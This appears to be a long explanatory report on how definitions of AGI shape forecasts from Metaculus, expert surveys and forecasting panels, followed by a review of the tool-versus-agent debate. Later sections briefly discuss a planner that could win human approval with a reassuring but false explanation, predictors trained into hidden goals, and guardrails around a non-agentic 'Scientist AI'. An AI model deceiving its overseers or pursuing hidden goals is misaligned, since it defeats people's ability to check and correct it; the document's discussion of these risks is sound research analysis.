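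The case against is stronger, because the game-playing network exists only to pass one of the four tests, which the clause is meant to prevent. The language model can describe the game but doesn't play it. If the test used a different Atari game instead of Montezuma's Revenge, the system would fail until someone built another network, so it isn't "a single system applicable to many problems". The system might also break the limit on practice. If the network trained for 10,000 hours before the company connected it to the language model, the system as a whole didn't learn the game in under 100 hours.

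It would be different if the language model had built the game player itself. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes something close to this. NetHack is a difficult dungeon game. Kenny had spent months trying to get language models to play it well, and expected success to depend on a scaffold carefully made by hand. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, using a scaffold it had written itself. Kenny didn't even read the code. The scaffold included small programs for the tedious parts of the game and files that served as Astra's memory.

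If Astra did the same for Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play, the system should count as unified, because Astra would have used its general ability to write the specialised software and could write different software for a different game. But the NetHack run wouldn't meet the other conditions. Astra played through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code, whereas the Metaculus question allows only what a player can see on the screen.

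Reasonable people could still disagree about such a system. If they do, the weaker question's author chooses two AI experts, and the three of them decide by majority vote. A forecaster therefore has to predict both what AI will be able to do and how three people will interpret "unified".

### How the dates have moved

In October 2025, the median for Barnett's question was October 2033. In June 2026 it was February 2033, according to Metaculus, and by early December it had moved to 15 April 2030. Metaculus's latest available median for the weaker question, published in the second half of 2026, is 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

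| When the forecast was made | Weaker question | Stronger question | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 6 years 2 months |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | 4 years 5 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap roughly halved in about a year, almost entirely because the stronger question's median moved earlier. The weaker question's median moved ten months later between October 2025 and June 2026, then back to about where it had started. These shifts don't mean that AI progress stopped and restarted, because the median tends to move later as early dates pass without the question resolving, unless there is enough good news to compensate. If the main obstacle is that nobody has run the test, a better model may do little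 to offset this.

Forecasters expect the stronger list to take longer, but the gap doesn't measure how much longer an agent takes than a tool, because both lists contain a task that requires action. The lists also differ in the length of the Turing test, the academic and programming questions, and whether they require a robot. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in software but slow progress in robotics would give a large gap even if they didn't think agency was difficult.

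The ordering rule doesn't apply either, since a system can meet the stronger criteria without meeting the weaker ones. It might build the car and pass the two-hour test but have too many SAT exams in its training data, in which case the stronger question could resolve first. Some forecasters also answered only one of the questions. As in the earlier example of three possible futures, the gap needn't equal the time anyone expects between the events.

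### Turing tests as a definition of AGI

Barnett later wrote another Metaculus question that uses one demanding conversation instead of four unrelated tests: a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the human participants are all experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try their best to identify the AI, while the human participants try their best to show that they are human.

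The AI passes if at least half of the expert judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five participants, this means at least half of the judges must rank it above at least one person. If the judges couldn't tell the AI from the humans, it would be equally likely to take any of the six places in a ranking, and would beat at least one person five times out of six, or 83% of the time. An AI can therefore meet the 50% threshold even if the judges can sometimes detect it.

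Samotsvety, a forecasting group, used a similar definition in January 2023. AGI would arrive when someone developed a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. Half of the judges had to find the AI more human than at least a third of the human participants. With five participants, a third rounds up to two, so the threshold is a little higher than Barnett's.

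Eight forecasters gave their probabilities:

| AGI by | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 31% | 40% |
| 2050 | 44% | 63% | 75% |
| 2100 | 67% | 81% | 93% |

Their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated Samotsvety's AGI forecast the best of the judgment-based ones in its literature review. Samotsvety pointed out that its track record came mostly from questions that resolve within a year, which makes it a weaker guide to its accuracy over decades. The forecast also predates GPT-4, so it is better evidence of what careful forecasters believed at the time than of when AGI will arrive.

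Taken literally, neither definition requires an agent. The AI has to remember what it said an hour ago and keep up a consistent character, but the judge starts every exchange. The human opponent's access to experts raises the standard for the AI's answers, but doesn't require the AI to run a project.

Samotsvety, however, told its forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" rather than literally, because judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become extremely capable and economically valuable. An AI that manages a large company, for example, might give itself away by being too quick or too patient. The instruction avoids ruling out such an AI, but it leaves each forecaster to decide what the spirit is. One might include the ability to run a company, while another might think only of a very convincing expert. That difference could account for some of the 26 years between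 the earliest and latest medians, but we can't tell how much from the published numbers.

### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

Metaculus didn't tell its forecasters to follow the spirit of its questions, but some may do so anyway, because "When will AGI arrive?" is easier to think about than a list of criteria involving an Atari game and a model Ferrari. If they do, the median is a forecast of whatever they personally mean by AGI.

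A question can stay open for years after AI seems to have met its intent. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a personal essay, argues that the weaker question seemed "resolved in spirit" as early as 2020 because of the language model GPT-3 and the Atari-playing system Agent57. It says the question stayed open because it requires a unified system that can learn Montezuma's Revenge. On the Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave the same two requirements as reasons to bet against it.

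News coverage is less careful. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the weaker question's median was January 2026. The headline says "human-like AI", but the forecast was about SAT problems and an Atari game. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was vaguer still. When he announced the "AGI era" in September 2026, he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three months later, the median forecast on the stronger Metaculus question was still more than three years away.

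Metaculus's numbers are also weak evidence that some forecasters have a question's label in mind rather than its resolution criteria. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI question's median of September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for "general" AI at the time.

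That isn't necessarily a contradiction. Medians don't add up exactly, only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question (compared with about 1,800 for the weaker one), and a superintelligence might not have a robot body. But anyone who thinks of the three labels as successive stages should find the order strange. Either the forecasters expect the model car or another detail to delay the stronger question, or different groups have different systems in mind.

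Questions closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI are harder to judge objectively. *Forecasting AGI* prefers a Manifold question about AI that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", though it acknowledges that the criteria are more subjective. Forecasters have fewer detailed criteria to ignore, but they have to guess how someone will judge "any intellectual task". People who use the stricter Metaculus list have doubts about it too. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the stronger question won't deserve to be called AGI. Only seven people had traded, so this is weak evidence.

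Their worry is reasonable because nearly all the tasks in both questions are short. An AI could pass a two-hour conversation, answer the exam questions, write the programs and build the model car, but lose track of an office project in its second week. The model car requirement could instead keep the stronger question open too long. The criteria can therefore give a date that is too early or too late for someone who wants to know when AI will do long jobs on its own, and the median alone doesn't show which.

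## How far do survey dates move when the wording changes?

Surveys ask experts when AI will be able to do human work in general, rather than using specific tests involving Atari games or model cars. The answers still depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, the median date was 2047 when the question asked about every task, but 2116 when it asked about every occupation.

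### The AI Impacts survey

These dates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times. In October 2023, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views about AI wouldn't be especially likely to reply. About 15% replied, giving 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

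One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than people. The FAOL question refers to an occupation as a "task" in the phrase "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply".

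Both definitions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

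Some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, so averaging the years directly wouldn't have worked. Adamczewski reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and found that the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years.

AI Impacts had asked almost the same questions in 2016 and 2022, and the date for occupations was much later each time:

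| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were coming soon, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

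The 2023 dates are probably too late. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, points out that in 2022 the researchers didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. The survey is more useful for showing how much the wording matters than for predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Why the two dates conflict

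Full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because machines that can do every task can also do every part of an occupation, such as a surgeon's job. FAOL could arrive earlier if the last task to be automated isn't part of any occupation.

The probabilities conflict just as clearly. The average curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. In Adamczewski's figures, the FAOL curve produced with the original method doesn't reach even 20% until 2051. As a group, the researchers thought machines were much more likely to be able to do every task by 2047 than to be able to do the jobs made up of those tasks.

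Sarma and colleagues read FAOL as including deployment. This would remove the conflict, but it contradicts the survey's instruction to ignore adoption. Some respondents may still have had deployment in mind.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and analysed 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. With groups that large, average opinion should be almost the same in both.

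The two answer formats don't explain it either, although they do affect the dates. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it only 17 years away. But both questions used both formats, and Adamczewski's figures show a large gap within each. These are the median answers:

| What respondents estimated | Every task | Every occupation |
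|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, the chance for occupations is lower even though it covers ten more years. These are medians, so a few people who answered "never" can't have caused the gap.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People answering the FAOL question could allow for a disaster, such as a world war, that delayed AI by decades.

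This could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Suppose the researchers thought that, if nothing disrupted science, FAOL had the same 50% chance of arriving by 2047 as HLMI. Even if every disruption prevented FAOL, they would have to think a disruption more than 60% likely for their overall chance to fall below 20%. AI Impacts didn't ask how likely a disruption was, but that estimate would be very pessimistic for the average AI researcher.

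The other difference is in the preceding questions. Before estimating FAOL, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated a date for that too. Thinking about the hardest job first probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. People answering the HLMI question didn't have to think of the hardest task.

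The answers about retail salespeople fit this explanation. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 50% chance that AI could replace them within 20 years, compared with 2% for all occupations. So the word "occupation" alone doesn't push dates into the next century. But nobody tested whether the gap would shrink if respondents to the HLMI question also had to name the hardest task first.

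In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two possibilities based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or, despite the instructions, they may have taken FAOL to require adoption, as Sarma and colleagues did. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents pictured a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or that they just didn't think carefully.

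Physical work is unlikely to be the main reason. When respondents named occupations that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, which includes more physical work, came third (56).

Confusion about adoption is harder to rule out. Adamczewski found that, for 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave FAOL a chance near zero and many others gave it a chance near 100%. Answers about HLMI did not split this way. The split would appear if some respondents were thinking about what machines could do and others about whether anyone would still have a job, but it would also appear if everyone understood the question and disagreed.

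### Do people think of a job as more than its tasks?

An explanation more closely related to agency is that "task" and "occupation" bring different kinds of work to mind. AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks, including folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a history essay, and most of these have a clear beginning and end. An occupation goes on for years, and the person doing it has to decide what needs doing, remember what they promised and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Respondents may have thought of HLMI as a machine that can do anything on a very long list, and of FAOL as a machine that can take over from a person.

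The answers about AI research give this some support. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, or by about 2042. But according to 80,000 Hours, their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043 was only 10%. Writing papers is much of what AI researchers do, and little of their other work is physical. The rest includes choosing a problem worth two years of work, supervising students and noticing that a project should be abandoned.

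These two answers are consistent, since a job can be harder than one of its parts, but they are only indirect evidence about agency. AI researchers know their own work better than other people's and may overestimate how hard it is to replace. It is plausible that they were thinking about long projects, but nobody asked them.

Whatever the cause, most people hear only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers, because the two questions should have the same answer. Pooling them gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It stops people choosing the date they prefer, but if half the respondents were answering a different question, 2073 isn't a good forecast of either event.

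### The effect of asking for "every" task

Dates can also move a long way when the change in wording doesn't involve agency. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The same people answered for 90% and 99% of tasks, and the median forecast gave an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

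HLMI and FAOL both require 100%, so one task or occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay them. But people don't always seem to take "every" literally. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about machines that could do "every or almost every task" that humans can do, and the date for a 50% chance was 2060. Although "almost every" is a lower standard, that date is no earlier than AI Impacts' 2022 result for every task. This is weak evidence because the surveys had different respondents, but it fits the idea that people take "every" literally only when something makes them think about the hardest case.

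Even surveys that use the term "HLMI" can ask different questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an online survey that used it for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work. The median was 2030, 17 years earlier than AI Impacts' date. The respondents also differed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals, and says that their views were common among people who work on AI safety. We can't tell how much of the 17-year difference is due to the definition and how much to who answered.

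### Two forecasts from the same panel

It is easier to compare two dates when the same group gives both. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked the panel about both AGI and software tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results:

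| | AGI | Eight-hour software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Software |
| Standard | Beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks | Succeeds 80% of the time |
| Cost limit | Five times the cost of human labour | None given |
| How the question resolves | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists | A result on METR's benchmark |
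| Experts' median | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters' median | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | 2028 |

The "if" in the table means that the dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median should fall between those years. This is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

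The forecast also depends on the panel's judgment, because AGI that met the definition in 2045 wouldn't count until most of the panel agreed that it did. Experts in 2026 were already arguing about whether AGI existed. The institute's description of the target isn't entirely consistent. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile and has no cost limit.

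Despite these complications, the dates are far apart. The experts expected AI to do an eight-hour software task reliably about 20 years before they expected AGI. Such a task requires an agent, because the system has to write code, run it, see what fails and try again. The experts may have been too cautious about software. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

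So the experts can't have thought that acting without help for a day was the main obstacle to AGI. They might have thought the main obstacle was acting without help for several months, since most projects take much longer than a day. But they could also have been thinking about the range of occupations, the cost, or how long the panel would take to agree. A forecaster who expected AI to run months-long software projects soon, but to take decades to match good lawyers, teachers and therapists, could give the same pair of dates.

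The panel's definition of AGI doesn't make clear how much agency it requires. The AI has to be better than professionals at 90% of their tasks, but the definition doesn't say how long a task is. Managing a lawsuit could count as one two-year task or as several hundred short ones. If it counts as several hundred, the few that involve keeping track of the whole case could fall within the 10% that the AI is allowed to fail. An AI that drafts every document very well but can't run the case might then qualify.

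### Nick Bostrom's judgement as a criterion

The Forecasting Research Institute had tried another way to define AGI in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts discussed long-term risks in teams and made forecasts. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

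| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

Having a single judge makes the question easy to resolve, but forecasters have to guess what Bostrom would require, including whether the system would have to act on its own.

The tournament also asked when a system would pass four tests similar to those on Metaculus: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields, programming problems and Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters gave only a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would call anything AGI by 2050, so they evidently thought a system would pass these tests well before he was likely to do so. The experts' dates for the two events were fairly close.

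After the tournament, a survey asked participants about AGI again, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. In the tournament, they had given Bostrom's affirmation a higher chance by 2050. ChatGPT came out while the survey was running, which should have raised their estimates if anything. But the comparison isn't exact. About 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom, while 78 answered the later one, and the survey didn't reward accuracy or have participants discuss their forecasts in teams. The forecasts are also too old to be much help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

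### Can these gaps measure the effect of agency?

Researchers seem to think that replacing a person is harder than doing the person's tasks one at a time, and agency is one plausible reason. The museum's AI, for example, couldn't replace the curator, even though it could write any letter the curator asked for.

But asking about jobs instead of tasks also changes, among other things, how reliable the AI must be. An AI that gets each task right 95% of the time will get through twenty in a row without a mistake only 36% of the time. Someone imagining such an AI would give a later date for jobs even if it never had to choose its own next step. Agency and reliability are also hard to separate, because a good agent can notice and correct a mistake before it matters.

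Cost changes too. An AI may draft a contract for a few pence, but if a lawyer has to spend an hour checking it, automating the whole job could cost more than employing a person. Finally, people may include more in a job than in a list of tasks, such as physical work, legal responsibility or the trust of customers. Any of these, or the order of the questions, could account for some of the 69-year gap.

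None of these surveys asked the same group to forecast dates for both agentic and non-agentic versions of the same AGI definition. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest by asking one panel about both AGI and eight-hour software tasks, but those questions have little in common except that both involve work.

A better comparison would keep the range of work, the standard and the cost limit the same. One version would ask when AI will beat a good professional at each task a person hands it. The other would ask when it will also do the professional's whole job for a year with nobody telling it what to do next. If the same people answered both, the difference between their dates would be a much better estimate of how many years they think agency adds. It would still be better to ask half of them about the tasks first and the rest about the job first, because earlier questions may have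 had a large effect on the answers about FAOL.

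## Would general AI be built as a tool or as an agent?

A non-agentic AGI could exist for decades before an agentic one if its developers had good reasons to limit it to answering questions. If turning it into an agent is easy and profitable, the two should arrive close together. People argued about which of these outcomes was more likely long before any AI was close to general.

### Karnofsky's "tool-AGI"

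The Singularity Institute feared that a superhuman AI would pursue the wrong goal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, evaluated the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and objected that it had neglected AI that doesn't pursue goals at all.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

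Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as almost the same program. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, using a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action with its likely results and some alternatives, while the agent executes it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the last step, they can choose either version. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also just list its candidate answers with a score for each.

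He thought an AGI used this way would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. He also thought it should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before carrying any out.

Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend what to collect, and people could stop reviewing some of these recommendations once they had proved reliable. If it needed to improve itself, it could do so for a set number of rounds and then produce a new tool. He took more seriously the objection that someone might build an agent to gain power before their rivals did. His reply, that this called for security measures against such people, isn't a reason to expect that nobody will try.

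If a tool-AGI can be turned into an agent by changing only its last step, a company that has the tool could have the agent almost immediately. That is plausible for a single action, such as a chess move. It is less clear for organizing a museum exhibition over six months, because the right action in the fifth month depends on which lenders withdrew in the fourth. The program has to recalculate after every result, and small mistakes can add up.

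### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but denied that it was simple or the obvious choice.

Google Maps can search efficiently because roads form a known network and the travel time on each stretch is easy to estimate, but general problems lack this structure. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed decades of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that could outdo them would have to do original research and write its own software. He thought Karnofsky had not explained how the program would do four difficult things: understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find a good plan among far too many to check, and explain that plan.

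The explanation matters because the user is supposed to be the safeguard. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for producing a cure for cancer, people may not be able to tell whether it would work by reading the sequence. Requiring plans that users understand and approve of creates a new problem, because a program could meet that requirement with a reassuring but false explanation.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually advises people. Computers move data around their memory and cars apply stability control in a skid without waiting for a person's approval. Programs consult people when human judgement is worth the delay, which it often isn't.

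### Gwern's economic argument

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools commercially because a person who has to approve every step slows a tool down.

The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the original time and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast the AI becomes.

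The problem gets worse as AI improves, even if the person's share is small at first. Suppose an insurer's AI takes nine minutes to assess a claim, and an employee takes one minute to approve it:

| Speed of the AI | AI's time | Employee's time | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 min | 1 min | 10 min | None |
| 10 times faster | 0.9 min | 1 min | 1.9 min | 5.3 times |
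| 100 times faster | 0.09 min | 1 min | 1.09 min | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 0 min | 1 min | 1 min | 10 times |

At first, removing the employee would save 10% of the time. Once the AI is 100 times faster, removing the employee would save 92%, and a rival without one could settle each claim about 12 times as fast. The rival might accept a somewhat less accurate AI to gain that speed.

People can also lower the quality of the work. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

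Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents. Waiting for human approval also matters less when the process being managed is slow. If a doctor takes a day to review the plan for a three-year drug trial, the trial is hardly delayed. Less frequent reviews cause less delay, but they also leave the AI to do more on its own. If the doctor approves the whole plan once and the AI then runs the trial, the AI is already an agent.

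Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, whose proposal for a non-agentic AI comes later in this section, agree with much of this. They expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems, and think only global coordination could prevent this. They disagree with Gwern mostly about what people should build.

### Gwern's intelligence argument

The second argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions, because a system learns more if it can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiments to run.

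Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, so ten tests are enough. Ten tests spaced evenly in advance would only narrow the range to about 90 degrees. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern, in which choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

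Some useful data doesn't exist until a system acts. A robot arm moving at random would almost never grip an object, so a recording would contain hardly any successes to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained.

Gwern extends the argument to choices inside the program, such as which parts of an input to give the most weight, how much computation to spend on a hard question, and how to design the next network. These choices improve results, but they don't all require an agent in the ordinary sense. For example, a language model can give more weight to the relevant words of a question without doing anything beyond answering it.

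Gwern also conflates how developers train a system with what the finished system does. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself, but it could then display its moves for a person to play, which would make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Gwern gives good reasons to think developers will use agent-like methods to train the best tools, but weaker reasons to think the finished systems must be agents. A tool-AGI could come before an agentic one if self-play or a few automated experiments were enough to train it, but not if training it required an AI that could run a research programme for years.

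### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can decline to act and just answer, which makes it a tool. It can therefore do as well as the tool where actions don't help, and better where they do.

This is true of the best possible systems, but a system that a company trains has to learn when to act. Gwern therefore also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are useless, and that it is in use long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

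Suppose a tool answers 90% of questions correctly. An agent tries out databases and search engines during its first 20 questions and answers only half of those questions correctly, eight fewer than the tool would. After that it answers 95% correctly. It then gains one correct answer on the tool for every 20 questions, so it needs 160 more questions to catch up, and the tool is the better choice for anyone with only 100.

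Training budgets create a similar problem. If two companies have the same amount of computation and one uses half of it to teach its system to act, that system may answer questions less well than the other company's. Adding options can't make the best one worse, but a limited search may not find it.

The proof adds little to forecasts because the ordering rule already implies that a tool would arrive no later than an agent. Neither can be used to estimate the gap between the two dates, which could be a week or 30 years.

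### Drexler's many services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, with no single system that can do everything. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating or designing circuits, and some would develop new services as needed. Gwern summarises Drexler's view as being that specialised tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

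Gwern quotes an earlier objection to this kind of plan from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and some would change before the software was ready. Software that could learn any new task would need general intelligence. Drexler's service for developing services addresses the number of tasks, but it makes the need for general intelligence harder to avoid, because a collection of services that can learn any task on request is general, whatever its structure.

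Whether such a collection of services would count as AGI depends on the definition. Metaculus's weaker question excludes a system "cobbled together" from specialised parts, so the services would probably fail even if together they passed every test. AI Impacts' question about high-level machine intelligence requires "unaided machines" to be able to do every task, but doesn't require a single machine to do them all, so the services could qualify if they needed no human help. They wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition if people had to start and connect all the tasks, because the systems wouldn't be "highly autonomous".

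In the museum example, one service could write to lenders, another could arrange insurance and a third could draw floor plans. When a lender withdraws a painting, someone or something has to notice and call on the right services. If the curator does this, the services are tools, but if a coordinating service does it for six months, the services together are an agent, even though most of them only do short tasks. An agentic definition of AGI could therefore be met without anyone building a single general agent.

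### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed recent plan for a non-agentic general AI. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals in it.

It has two parts. A world model produces theories about what causes the observed data and weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits. An inference machine then estimates the probability that an answer to a question is true, taking all the theories into account. Suppose one theory has a weight of 70% and gives a new drug a 2% chance of causing serious harm, while another has a weight of 30% and puts the chance at 60%. The weighted average is 19.4%, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would report 2%.

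Scientist AI also has to separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A language model that learns to imitate people can pick up their mistakes, lies and goals. Scientist AI would treat a written claim as something to explain, and its truth as one possible explanation.

Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency depends on three things: intelligence, affordances (the actions available to the system) and goal-directedness. Each is a matter of degree. Their proposed Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible, but it could only report probabilities and would have no preference about what happens next. They argue that it could still be general, because it could answer questions in any field, propose hypotheses and help design experiments. If it worked, it might score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten mental abilities, but it wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI.

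### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks answers with too high a risk of harm, along with laws and other security measures. The guardrail might prevent dangerous uses, but a user could presumably still create an agent for a harmless task, such as running a museum exhibition. This makes a long gap between tool AGI and agent AGI less likely.

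Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted AI says that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the AI says the bank is safe, that may also come true. Either prediction could be accurate, so a system that aims only for accuracy needs another way to choose between them. The 2025 paper suggests asking for predictions about a hypothetical world that the AI can't influence. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in the later version of the design, the choice arises in the scaffold instead of the predictor. People can then inspect the rule for choosing a prediction, but someone still has to decide what that rule is.

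Training could also accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unlikely. It requires that training never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, and proves, under stated assumptions, that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar error score, and *C* is the most that training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

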